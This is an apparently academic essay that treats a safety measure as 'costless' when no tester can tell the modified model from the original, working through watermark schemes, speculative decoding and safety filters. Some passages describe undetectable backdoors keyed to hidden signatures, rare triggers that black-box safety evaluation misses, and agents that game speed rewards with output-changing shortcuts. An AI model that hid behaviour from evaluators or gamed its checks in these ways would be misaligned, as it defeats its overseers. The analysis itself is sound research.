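A tester who may send 1,000 prompts can detect much smaller changes than one who may send only one. Suppose that, for every prompt, the responses of M and M′ have a total variation distance of at most d, and that each response is independent of the earlier ones. Then no tester with n prompts has an advantage above n × d.

The proof replaces M's responses with M′'s one at a time. In the first transcript, M gives all n responses. In the second, M′ gives the first response and M gives the rest. In the third, M′ gives the first two, and so on until M′ gives all n. Each swap changes the source of one response, so it changes the probability that the tester answers "modified" by at most d. After n swaps, the total change is at most n × d. The tester may choose each prompt after reading the earlier responses, because the bound d applies to every prompt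 it could choose.

How close a tester can get to this bound depends on the kind of change. In the covert limits example, where d = 0.0003, if M would never have given the weakened answers, the tester can identify M′ from a single one. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts from ordinary traffic then has an advantage of up to 0.26, close to the bound of 0.30. With 10,000 prompts, the advantage can reach 0.95.

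A slight shift in probabilities builds up more slowly. In the earlier yes-or-no example, where d = 0.1, the bound n × d reaches 1 after ten answers and rules out nothing, but the best tester has an advantage of only 0.26. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits total variation distance in terms of KL divergence, comes closer:

advantage ≤ √(n × KL / 2) = √(10 × 0.0204 / 2) ≈ 0.32

The square root means that a tester needs about four times as many answers to double a small advantage.

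Differences accumulate across tokens as they do across responses. If M and M′ differ by at most 0.001 at every token, whatever came before, a 500-token response may differ by as much as 0.39, and the simple bound gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues regard low distortion of individual token distributions as a fairly weak guarantee for a watermark, because long or repeated responses may be distorted more.

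The bound fails when responses depend on each other. For example, a system could draw one response to each prompt from M's distribution, store it, and repeat it whenever the same prompt comes back. Each first response follows M's distribution exactly, so the distance for a single query is zero, but a tester could probably recognise the system by sending a creative-writing prompt twice. Wang and Shang report a milder form of this problem in a watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which preserves the distribution of a single response but reduces variety by reusing a fixed cycle of key values. Wang and Shang therefore define two games. A watermark is "distortion-free" if it passes the first, in which the tester gets one response of unknown origin. To be undetectable, it must also pass the second, in which the tester can query the watermarked system as well.

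### How much computing power the tester has

Cryptographers distinguish versions of indistinguishability by the testers they allow. The last row of the table is for systems that have no security parameter.

| Version | Permitted testers | Permitted advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Any algorithm | Exactly 0 |
| Statistical | Any algorithm, with a limit on queries but not on computation | Negligible |
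| Computational | Any algorithm that runs in polynomial time | Negligible |
| Concrete | Any algorithm within a stated budget of queries and time | At most a stated number ε |

The random numbers used to draw tokens show most clearly how the statistical and computational versions differ. Software usually takes these numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. With a 128-bit seed there are at most 2^128 possible sequences, far fewer than truly random draws could produce over a long text. A tester with unlimited computing power could try every seed and notice that one of them reproduces the whole text. If the generator is cryptographically secure, no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guess, so replacing truly random numbers with pseudorandom ones satisfies the computational version even though it fails the statistical one.

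Watermarks depend on this gap. Zhao and colleagues define undetectability only in its computational version because the statistical version is impossible.

Limiting the tester's computing power makes the game easier to pass only if the modification contains a secret. If a fine-tuned model M′ uses no key, an efficient tester with copies of both M and M′ built in can calculate the probability that each model gives to a response, and answer "modified" if M′ gives the higher one. This is the best possible test, and its advantage on one response equals the total variation distance. It takes little more time than running the two models, so for such a model the computational version is about as hard to pass as the statistical one. The test doesn't work on a watermarked model because the tester doesn't know the key and can't calculate the probability under M′.

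The word "negligible" also loses its meaning when there is no key. It describes how an advantage shrinks as λ grows, but a particular filter on a particular model gives one fixed pair of systems, so the advantage is a single number. Even for keyed schemes, an asymptotic statement doesn't guarantee anything at a particular key length. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) instead bounds an attacker's success against encryption as a function of the attacker's resources. A developer can do the same for a safety measure by stating the number of queries, the computing time and the largest permitted advantage.

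### What the tester can see

Indistinguishability is easiest to achieve when the tester sees only text. If a service also returns token probabilities, a tester can detect much smaller shifts. Suppose M gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and M′ gives it 0.51. A tester who sees only the text needs about 10,000 answers to guess which model produced them correctly 84% of the time, while one who also sees the probabilities needs only one answer to tell.

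A tester who can time responses can also detect the delay a filter adds, and one who can read the weights will recognise any fine-tuned model by comparing the files, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. Access to weights therefore makes the game useless for measuring what customers lose, although it helps someone checking whether a developer has altered a model.

A complete claim must specify all of these choices. A developer might say: "We compared the model with and without the filter. No tester has an advantage above 0.05 if they see 1,000 prompts from last month's business traffic, read only the text, and compute for at most an hour on one graphics processor." To derive this from the simple bound, the developer would have to show that the average distance per prompt is at most 0.00005, or one changed response in 20,000.

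Passing the game doesn't show that the measure is useful or even harmless. Christ and colleagues mention earlier work that used the same kind of cryptographic definition to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks.

### When the changes are improvements

Critics can fairly object that the standard is too strict because improvements also fail it. A model that has only stopped using exclamation marks is distinguishable from M, but few customers would call that a cost. Christ and colleagues defend strictness for watermarks by arguing that people use language models for so many purposes that any noticeable change is likely to do harm somewhere. This is a good reason to distrust an improvement in average performance, but a weaker reason to reject every improvement, especially for safety measures, many of which are meant to change behaviour.

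A one-sided definition permits gains and limits losses. Name a class C of efficient scores between 0 and 1, for which higher is better, and a tolerance e. M′ meets the definition if, for every score s in C,

(mean of s under M′) ≥ (mean of s under M) − e

With e = 0.03, OpenAI's retrained GPT-5-Mini would meet this requirement on science, mathematics and needless refusal, where its scores stayed the same or rose. It would fail on conversation, where its score fell by 0.05, and on style, where its score fell by 0.06. With e = 0.06, it would pass on all five if the published scores are exact. It would still fail the indistinguishability game with a limit of 0.06, because its score on needless refusal rose by 0.21.

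If the developer avoids choosing scores by letting C contain every efficient one, the one-sided definition again forbids improvements. If s is an efficient score, so is 1 − s, and a rule that stops 1 − s from falling by more than e also stops s from rising by more than e. The definition therefore becomes a two-sided limit on every score. To permit improvements, someone has to decide which direction is better for each score. That is easy for correct answers, but reasonable users disagree about length, caution and warmth.

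The one-sided version therefore loses much of the game's appeal. The developer can no longer claim that nobody will notice the change. Like benchmark parity, the one-sided version protects only the tasks and qualities that the class covers, and with a class of four benchmarks it is benchmark parity without an upper limit. Gains and losses can also cancel within a score, unless the class has a separate score for each subject. A developer can strengthen the guarantee by adding scores for particular languages, professions and kinds of request, but this requires more testing.

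### A precedent in faster text generation

Engineers who speed up language models already call a method "lossless" if it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. A large model normally needs one full pass through its weights for each token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in one pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for accepting and replacing drafted tokens that leaves the target model's distribution exactly unchanged.

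Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that the target model and the draft model assign to token x. The draft model samples x. The system keeps x if q(x) ≤ p(x), and otherwise keeps it with probability p(x)/q(x). If it rejects x, it samples a replacement y from the tokens where p(y) > q(y), with probability proportional to p(y) − q(y).

Suppose the target model gives yes and no a probability of 0.5 each, and the draft model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The draft model proposes yes 60% of the time, and the system keeps five-sixths of those proposals, which yields 50% yes. It keeps every no, which yields 40%. In the remaining 10% of cases, it rejects a yes and replaces it with no, the only token the draft model underrated. The result is 50% yes and 50% no, the same distribution the target model would produce on its own.

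The general proof has the same two parts. The system outputs x as an accepted draft with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which always add up to p(x). The guarantee therefore holds for every draft model, even one that picks tokens at random, and a bad draft model only makes the system slower.

In the example, the system accepts 90% of drafts, which is 1 minus the total variation distance of 0.1. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. It could be useful for more than speed, because a developer who lets M′ draft for M can estimate the average distance between their token distributions from the share of rejected tokens.

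Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarisation model two to three times as fast. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues used a similar method to make DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times as fast. A tester who timed the responses could tell such a system from the original, so it is indistinguishable only to a tester who sees just the text. The method also uses more arithmetic. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that a system that drafts five tokens at a time and accepts 80% of them runs up to 3.69 times as fast but performs 1.63 times as many operations. Lossless output doesn't guarantee a gain in speed, either. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that only two configurations were faster than ordinary generation in tests on consumer hardware.

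Engineers distinguish methods that accept more drafts by changing the distribution from methods that preserve it. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) calls the first kind relaxed or lossy and the second strict or lossless. A method doesn't count as lossless just because its benchmark scores held up. Safety researchers have no comparable convention for "costless".

Because computers round numbers, Chen and colleagues claim only that the distribution is unchanged "within hardware numerics". The documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, includes the same qualification on its *Speculative Decoding* page and distinguishes the mathematical guarantee from tests of the code.

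*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) measured how often rounding changes the text in Orthrus, a system that drafts and checks text within a single model. Orthrus was set to always choose the most probable token, so a lossless system should reproduce the original model's text exactly. Over 1,190 prompts, the texts matched 45% of the time with the 16-bit number format BF16, 87% with the more precise FP16, and 100% with 32-bit numbers. In BF16, they matched for 88% of English grammar corrections but only 11% of English poems. Benchmark scores showed no systematic loss in either 16-bit format.

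Rounding also affects ordinary generation, so a fair game needs the same control as a flip count, which is to compare M with itself. If a tester gets an advantage of 0.02 in that control, an advantage of 0.02 when comparing M with M′ is no evidence that the intervention made the two distinguishable.

Rounding can also be used to excuse real faults. In *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that two published systems for processing many requests at once produced repeated words and meaningless symbols, despite competitive reported speeds. ROUGE, a common score based on word overlap, can miss such failures because repetitive text may still share enough words with the reference. The mathematics of speculative decoding was sound, but the code did not keep track of where each token belonged. After Zhang and colleagues corrected this in their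 own version, 90.8 to 97.3% of outputs matched ordinary generation exactly, and they attribute the remaining mismatches to rounding.

*SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents rewrite the decoding software and rewards them for speed, so it has to separate rounding from faults automatically. An agent may find a shortcut that changes the output without lowering test scores. When Li and colleagues planted a fault that made some tokens more likely than they should be, the changes in task accuracy were too small to tell from zero. Requiring identical text would reject sound systems too. *SpecPilot* instead feeds each output back through the original model and counts the tokens that model would not have chosen. The standard software already disagrees with this check on 0.72% of tokens, almost all of them near-ties. *SpecPilot* rejects a new version if its disagreement rate is higher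 by more than half a percentage point at 95% confidence, or if it makes significantly more choices that are clearly wrong according to the original model.

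## Watermarks that pass the game

Christ and colleagues defined undetectability and built a watermark that meets the definition, even against testers who can send any prompt. The watermark keeps the model's token probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the random numbers used to sample tokens. Someone with the secret key can recompute those numbers and check whether a text follows them. To everyone else the numbers look random, so the text looks like ordinary output from M.

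### Choosing each bit with a secret number

The scheme works on bits, so it first encodes each token as a string of zeros and ones. GPT-4 has 100,277 tokens, so each one needs 17 bits. The model's token probabilities determine the probability that each bit is 1. For example, if the tokens whose code starts with 1 have a total probability of 0.7, the first bit is 1 with probability 0.7.

In the simplest version, the developer draws a secret list of random numbers u₁, u₂, … between 0 and 1, one for each bit of the response, and M′ follows this rule:

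bit j = 1 if uⱼ ≤ pⱼ(1), and 0 otherwise

Here pⱼ(1) is the model's probability that bit j is 1. If it is 0.7, then uⱼ = 0.42 gives a 1 and uⱼ = 0.85 gives a 0. A uniform random number falls below 0.7 exactly 70% of the time, so a reader who doesn't know the list sees the same distribution that M would produce. But the list works for only one response, because if M′ used it again for the same prompt, it would write the same text word for word.

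A pseudorandom function can supply as many numbers as the developer needs. This is a function F with a short secret key, and no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish its outputs from truly random ones. M′ can use F(r, j) as the number for bit j, where r is a label that differs for every response. The detector also needs r but is given only the text. If the labels were a running count, the developer would have to keep the count and the detector would have to try every value. Writing the label into the response would visibly change the text.

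Their solution is to use the opening of the response as its label.

1. M′ samples bits in the ordinary way. After each bit it adds −log₂ of that bit's probability to a running total. This quantity is the bit's surprisal, or empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ, M′ takes everything it has written so far as the label r.
3. M′ chooses each later bit i by comparing F(r, i) with the model's probability that the bit is 1.

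A total surprisal of 128 bits means that M had at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of producing that opening, so two responses will almost never share a label. If tokens carry 2 bits of surprisal on average, the label takes about 64 tokens. A response that ends sooner gets no watermark. A tester who asks for a fixed sentence learns nothing, because predictable tokens add almost nothing to the total and M′ keeps sampling normally. A second version sets a new label whenever enough surprisal has built up again, which lets the detector work from an excerpt.

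### Why a successful tester would break the pseudorandom function

To prove that nobody can notice the watermark, Christ and colleagues first replace F with a truly random function. Each new label then gives fresh random numbers, so the response has exactly M's distribution. Only a repeated label could reveal M′. For any prompt, the next response repeats a particular earlier label with probability at most 2^(−λ), because M′ fixes a label only once the label's probability is that low. Among q responses there are fewer than q²/2 pairs, so the chance of any repeat is below q²/2^(λ+1). For a million responses and λ = 128, this bound is about 1.5 × 10^(−27).

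Now put F back. Suppose some efficient tester could tell M′ from M. An attacker could use this tester against F itself. The attacker receives a black box that contains either F or a truly random function, runs the watermarking procedure with numbers from the box, and lets the tester query the result. If the tester notices a watermark, the attacker answers "F". With a truly random function there is almost nothing to notice, so this procedure would distinguish F from random, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do. The two steps together give a bound:

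advantage against the watermark ≤ advantage against F + q²/2^(λ+1)

The only assumption is that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Most of cryptography needs at least this assumption. A tester with unlimited computing power could still detect the watermark. Christ and colleagues calculate that about 2,560 responses would be enough to expose a scheme that uses a 128-bit key and marks every response, but the tester would have to run the detector with all 2^128 keys.

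### How the detector scores a text

The detector recomputes the number u for each bit and gives the bit a score:

score = ln(1/u) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if the bit is 0

If the writer didn't use the key, u has nothing to do with the bit, and the average score is 1. In watermarked text a 1 appears only when u is small enough, which raises the score. When the model gives the bit probability p of being 1, the expected score is

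1 + ln 2 × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p), the entropy of the bit, measures how unpredictable it is. The last column of the table gives the number of such bits needed for the expected total score to be five standard deviations above that of unmarked text. The score of each unmarked bit has a standard deviation of 1, so this number is (5 / (ln 2 × H))².

| Probability of the likelier value | Entropy in bits | Expected score | Bits needed |
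|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.69 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.33 | about 240 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.06 | about 8,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1.008 | about 400,000 |

The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model, but it has to try every possible opening because the end of the label is unknown. For a 500-token response of 8,500 bits, this takes about 36 million evaluations of F.

The proven detection guarantee is much weaker than the table suggests. To make false alarms negligible, Christ and colleagues set the threshold at λ standard deviations, and they guarantee detection only when the response's total surprisal is at least (4/ln 2) × λ × √L, where L is its length in bits. With λ = 128, a text would need about 546,000 bits, or 32,000 tokens, to meet this condition even if every bit were a fair coin toss, and real text is far less random. A developer could lower the threshold without making the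 watermark more noticeable, because the threshold isn't used to generate the text, but this would cause more false alarms. Wang and Shang consider none of the earlier undetectable schemes practical.

### Answers that are too predictable to mark

A better scoring rule would not help with nearly deterministic answers. Suppose M answers "Paris" 99.9% of the time when asked for the capital of France. People write "Paris" too, so a detector that rarely makes false accusations can flag that word under only a tiny fraction of keys. M′ must also answer "Paris" about 99.9% of the time, or a tester would notice, so almost all of its answers to this question go unflagged.

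Christ and colleagues prove this in general. If a scheme marks a noticeable share of responses whose surprisal is at most t bits, a tester can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. There are at most 2^t such responses to a prompt, and the tester estimates how often each one appears. This is feasible for t = 10, which allows at most 1,024 responses, but infeasible for t = 128.

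High average entropy is not enough either. A model could return an empty response 99% of the time and otherwise write 100,000 random bits. Its average entropy would be over 1,000 bits, but an undetectable scheme could mark only about 1% of its responses. M′ therefore tracks the surprisal of the particular response it is writing.

Tang, Uberti and Shlomi (2023), in *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models*, reach the same conclusion for deterministic models, where a watermark can preserve quality only by almost never changing the output. They also prove that a tester who knows M's distribution on a fixed prompt can expose any watermark that its own detector can find. This seems to contradict Christ and colleagues, but the two set-ups differ. In Tang and colleagues' set-up, the key and the text so far completely determine the next token's probabilities, so a tester can measure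 them by submitting the same text repeatedly. Christ and colleagues' M′ instead treats submitted text as part of the prompt and starts a fresh label after it.

Christ and colleagues' original scheme can handle tokens with less than one bit of entropy, but its detector needs a long stretch of unaltered text. Later undetectable schemes tolerate scattered edits by using pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. These schemes generally required many tokens with entropy comparable to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In 2026, *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* by Mazor, Morgan and Pass reduced this requirement, for random substitutions, to one bit in a constant fraction of the tokens, however large the vocabulary.

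*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) combines undetectability with protection against forgery. An efficient attacker without the key can't write a text that the detector accepts unless the text closely resembles something the model wrote. This matters to developers because someone might try to frame them for harmful text.

### Indistinguishable text can still be expensive

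Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme, which shows how much extra computation the text can hide. M′ writes complete responses, discarding each one until it finds a response that has surprisal above 6λ and that a keyed pseudorandom function maps to a string of b zeros. The detector applies the same function and looks for the zeros, so it wrongly flags other text with probability 2^(−b).

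A sufficiently surprising response passes with probability 2^(−b), so M′ generates 1 + 2^b responses on average for each one it delivers. With b = 10, the false-alarm rate is about 0.1% and M′ generates an average of 1,025 responses per answer. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would take about a million responses. Some answers can also take far longer than the average. If only 1% of M's responses to a prompt are surprising enough, M′ delivers 99% of its answers at the first attempt, but the remaining 1% take about 102,000 further attempts each. A tester who measured response times would identify M′ very quickly.

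The main construction avoids this waste by choosing one bit at a time. For each token, it runs the model once, as M does, and evaluates F at most 17 times, which takes very little compute compared with running a large model.

### Schemes that favour some tokens

The best-known practical watermark, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), does change the model's token probabilities. Before each token, a keyed function of the preceding text divides the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and the system makes green tokens more likely. The detector counts green tokens, which make up about half of unmarked text and a larger share of watermarked text.

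This distorts the output even when averaged over all keys. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the system multiplies the weight of every green token by about 12, as Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues did in *MarkMyWords* (2023) when sampling at temperature 1. If only the right token is green, its probability rises to 0.99. If only the wrong token is green, the right token's probability falls to 0.42. If both have the same colour, their probabilities stay the same. When all four colourings are equally likely, the right token's average probability is about 0.80, so the wrong token appears about twice as often as before.

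### Schemes that work for one response

Other schemes preserve each token's probability but reuse random numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed computing these numbers from the key and the preceding few tokens. Christ and colleagues note that the outputs are indistinguishable from M's only as long as no two of them share a run of that many tokens. Testers can easily break this condition by sending the same prompt twice. *MirrorMark* (2026) points out that Aaronson's method always picks the same token for the same prompt and key.

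Wang and Shang say that with Kuditipudi and colleagues' fixed cycle of key values, the number of different responses to a prompt grows only in proportion to the cycle's length. If there are 256 possible starting points, each leading to one response, a tester who asks for a short story 20 times has a better than even chance of getting the same story twice, whereas M would almost never repeat a whole story.

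Zhao and colleagues mention rotating among several keys as a partial remedy. This reduces the distortion across multiple responses, but the detector has to try every key, which takes longer and produces more false alarms. Wang and Shang instead let the key sequence branch. At each token the system moves at random to one of d possible next states, so the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. With d = 2 and 50 tokens, it grows by a factor of about 10^15.

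Detection is also much faster with the branching scheme. On a 256-token text, it took about 8 seconds, compared with 49,025 seconds (over 13 hours) for Kuditipudi and colleagues' software and 2,040 seconds for Wang and Shang's faster version of that software. However, Wang and Shang prove undetectability only for a separate theoretical construction, assuming that learning from noisy data is hard.

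### SynthID-Text in Gemini

Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token through a tournament. The system computes a seed from a key and the previous four tokens, and uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. With three rounds, the system draws eight candidates from the model's distribution and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin toss breaks ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token. The paper's experiments generally used 30 rounds.

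Matches between two candidates preserve the model's odds on average over the seeds. The scores are random, so each candidate has an equal chance of winning, and the winner is as likely to be any given token as a single draw from the model. Matches among three candidates can change the odds. Suppose two candidates are the token "cat" and one is "dog". Both copies of "cat" have the same score, so "cat" and "dog" each win outright a quarter of the time, and a random draw among the three candidates decides the rest. "Cat" wins with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, instead of the 2/3 that would preserve the odds. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for developers who want a stronger watermark and accept some loss of quality.

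The entropy limit applies here as well. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, show that after one round the expected share of tokens with a score of 1 is

¾ − ¼ Σ p(x)²

where the sum runs over all tokens x. Unmarked text has a share of 0.5. For two equally likely tokens the formula gives 0.625, and for a 99-to-1 choice it gives 0.505. Each round also leaves less randomness for the next. Chen and colleagues therefore weakened every round by mixing in 20% of the distribution from before it, which still preserves the odds on average. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of 150-token texts detected from a small Llama model rose from 75.1% to 79.7%.

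Preserving each token's odds doesn't guarantee that the whole response is undistorted, because the same four tokens may occur twice and produce the same seed. SynthID-Text therefore watermarks a token only the first time its context appears and samples normally after that. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) notes that this weakens the watermark, and turns the safeguard off in its experiments.

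Dathathri and colleagues distinguish guarantees for a single token, a single response and a chosen number of responses. They configured SynthID-Text for the single-response guarantee, which they acknowledge somewhat reduces variety between responses. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) makes the same choice for its own system and checks for repeated contexts only within one response.

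This configuration does not pass the full game. Suppose a tester asks for a coin toss in many separate conversations, and the four tokens before the answer are always the same, so the seed is too. In a round where "heads" scores 1 and "tails" scores 0, heads wins unless both candidates are tails, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. Over 30 rounds, nearly all the probability usually ends up on one answer. The coin is fair when averaged over all keys, but a service uses one key for a long time, so the tester would see the same answer almost every time. Preventing this would require storing contexts across responses, which adds computation and leaves fewer tokens to mark.

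*TextSeal* (2026) describes SynthID-Text as the state-of-the-art distortion-free watermark. SynthID-Text is distortion-free for a single response, but a customer who samples hundreds of answers to one prompt, for instance to create training data, needs a guarantee that covers all the answers together.

In the live test, Dathathri and colleagues assessed user feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and concluded that the watermark preserved text quality. A sample this large can reveal very small changes in average satisfaction. If half the responses carried the watermark and users gave positive feedback on 1% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 0.009 percentage points. But ratings of individual responses can't show a loss of variety between responses, the weakness the theory predicts. The live test is therefore unusually strong evidence of benchmark parity.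 The proof covers every prompt, but only one response at a time.

SynthID-Text adds negligible delay by itself. Dathathri and colleagues give two methods for combining it with speculative decoding. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark.

### Whether ordinary prose needs so strict a standard

Piet and colleagues argue that indistinguishability is not crucial for watermarks in natural language. They compared four schemes on 296 book reports, short stories and invented news articles, using a Llama 3 model to rate quality. Among settings that lowered quality by at most 1%, the green-list scheme usually needed the fewest tokens for detection. At temperatures up to 0.7, its detector found the watermark in about 60 tokens or fewer in the median text, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The green-list scheme was also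 the only one of the four that no settings can make indistinguishable. On this view, a developer who insists on indistinguishability accepts a weaker watermark to avoid a difference that readers wouldn't notice.

This is plausible for prose, where many words would do equally well and favouring one of them does little harm. But the evidence is limited to a benchmark of three kinds of writing. Piet and colleagues also ran tests on code, where the same settings made performance much worse. Llama 3 8B passed 17.5% of a set of programming tests without a watermark, 11% with the green-list scheme, and 11.5% with a version of Aaronson's method. Aaronson's method preserves the odds of each token, but this version computed its random numbers from only three preceding tokens. Short sequences recur constantly in code, so the same random numbers probably recurred too, which could explain the drop.

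On multiple-choice questions, the green-list settings caused 5 to 10% more mistakes for Llama 2 and 2 to 7% more for Mistral, mainly because the bias towards green tokens decided the answer when the model was unsure. The watermark had no benefit here, because the answers were too short for the detector to find it. Piet and colleagues conclude that indistinguishability is crucial for such tasks, where changing any token can make the answer wrong.

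Only distribution-preserving schemes with a long enough list of fixed random numbers let the model pass as many programming tests as it did unmarked. The most efficient of these marked only 28% of programs at temperature 1 and none at lower temperatures. Code has little entropy, so a watermark has to either distort it or leave most of it unmarked. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't easily use one scheme for prose and another for code, since many responses contain both. An undetectable scheme is the safer choice for such a product because, when text is too predictable to mark, the user still gets a working program, only without a watermark.

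## Why a measure that changes behaviour cannot pass the full game

An undetectable watermark leaves the odds of every response unchanged. Most other safety measures are meant to change some of those odds, so that M′ stops writing certain things that M would write. In the full game, a distinguisher can prompt for one of those things and use the response to tell M′ from M.

### Asking for the forbidden answer

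Suppose M answers a certain prompt with a recognisable harmful output, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, with probability u. A safety measure lowers that probability to u′. The distinguisher sends the prompt and checks the response, then answers "unmodified" if the response is harmful and "modified" if it isn't:

Pr["modified" when facing M′] = 1 − u′

Pr["modified" when facing M] = 1 − u

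Adv(D) = u − u′

The distinguisher's advantage equals the reduction in the probability of harm. If the measure cuts that probability from 0.90 to 0.10, the distinguisher gets an advantage of 0.80 from one prompt.

A developer who publishes a successful safety test therefore also publishes a distinguisher. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) retrained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, to refuse harmful requests. This cut the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of such requests, from 68.4% to 40.4%. An algorithm that sends the model one random HarmBench prompt and applies the same judge to the response has an advantage of 0.28. If it sends 20 prompts and answers "modified" when at most 10 of the responses are harmful, its advantage is about 0.80. OpenAI's retrained GPT-5-Mini is harder to recognise because the original model rarely behaved unsafely. The advantage there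 is about 0.06 per test case.

The game's limit on changes in quality scores also applies to safety scores, which leads to the same conclusion. If the permitted advantage is 0.01, a measure that passes can make the model at most one percentage point less likely to give nerve-agent instructions.

### Where the argument breaks down

The tester must be able to find a prompt on which the measure acts, see the changed response and recognise the harm. M must also produce the harmful output noticeably more often than M′.

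Finding a prompt that distinguishes the two models is easy if the measure targets ordinary harmful requests, but it may be infeasible if the harmful behaviour depends on a secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes models that generalise like the original but behave differently on a sparse set of inputs. One way to build such a backdoor is to have the model check each input for a hidden digital signature, which nobody without the key can forge. The definition of an undetectable backdoor in *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT course, requires the honest and backdoored classifiers to be computationally indistinguishable. Suppose M is the backdoored model and a developer restores the honest one, M′. Then M′ is safer than M and passes the full game. This is an exception, but the measure protects users only from attackers who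 hold the key.

Triggers can also be hard to find because they are rare. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers an evaluator who draws prompts from a fixed distribution. If two models differ only on trigger inputs with a total probability of at most ε, the total variation distance for one query is at most ε, however different the models are on the triggers. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 prompts give the evaluator an advantage of at most 0.01. In the full game, the tester can search for a trigger instead of relying on random draws. A developer who fixes an obscure jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, may pass until somebody publishes the prompt.

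A measure can also prevent harm and still pass if the harm cannot be recognised. Suppose M recommends constants for a random-number generator that let an attacker who knows a secret predict its output. The standardised generator DUAL_EC_DRBG had such a backdoor. If M′ recommends constants without a backdoor, and nobody without the secret can tell them from M's, then M′ passes and its users are safer.

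A measure can also prevent harm without changing the response, for example by alerting staff who investigate later. If M would produce the harmful output only once in a billion tries, a measure that eliminates that output is practically undetectable, but it prevents very little harm per prompt.

None of these exceptions covers a filter or a round of training that stops a model from answering plainly dangerous questions, so such a measure fails the full game if it works.

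### The smallest change that makes a model safe

A developer could still ask how much a safe system must differ from M. Suppose M responds unsafely to some prompt with probability u. An always-safe system does so with probability zero. These probabilities differ by u, so the total variation distance between M and any always-safe system on that prompt is at least u.

The conditioned model, which we call Mₛ, attains this minimum. It removes the unsafe responses and scales up the safe ones in proportion:

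Mₛ(y) = M(y) / (1 − u) if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe

Suppose M responds with dangerous instructions 20% of the time, a general warning 50% of the time and a refusal 30% of the time. Then Mₛ gives the warning with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the refusal with probability 0.375. The distance is

½ (0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075) = 0.2

The same calculation works in general. Conditioning moves a total probability of u from the unsafe responses to the safe ones, so half the sum of the absolute changes is u.

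Mₛ isn't the only system at this distance. A filter that replaces every unsafe response with a stock message is also at a distance of exactly u, because it too moves a probability of u and leaves everything else alone. KL divergence separates the two. Lee and colleagues prove that for any always-safe distribution r,

KL(r ‖ M) = −ln(1 − u) + KL(r ‖ Mₛ)

The proof takes one step, since M(y) = (1 − u) · Mₛ(y) for every safe y. The last term is zero only when r equals Mₛ, so Mₛ is the unique closest safe distribution. (The divergence in the other direction, from M to r, is infinite, as for any filter that removes an answer completely.)

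In the example, Mₛ has a divergence of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 nats. If M would write the filter's stock message once in a billion tries, the filter has a divergence of 0.2 × ln(0.2/10⁻⁹) ≈ 3.8 nats. The two systems change equally many responses, but the filter's divergence is larger because the stock message is far less typical of M.

### Using the conditioned model as the reference

Mₛ is a fairer reference than M for a measure meant to change behaviour. The referee plays the same game but puts either M′ or Mₛ behind the interface. Removing an unsafe response then no longer counts against the measure. On a prompt that M always answers safely, a needless refusal or a clumsier answer still counts against it, because Mₛ and M are identical there.

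The new reference also makes the game a test of safety. If no efficient tester can tell M′ from Mₛ with an advantage above ε, and an efficient algorithm can recognise unsafe responses, then for any prompt the tester can find, M′ gives an unsafe response with probability at most ε. A measure that does nothing would score perfectly in the original game, but here it fails because the tester can tell it from Mₛ with an advantage of u. A measure that refuses everything also fails.

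A developer can sample from Mₛ by rejection sampling, which means drawing responses from M until one is safe. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this method gives exactly the conditioned distribution but has no guaranteed limit on the number of draws. The average number of draws is 1/(1 − u), which is 1.25 when u = 0.2 and 1,000 when u = 0.999.

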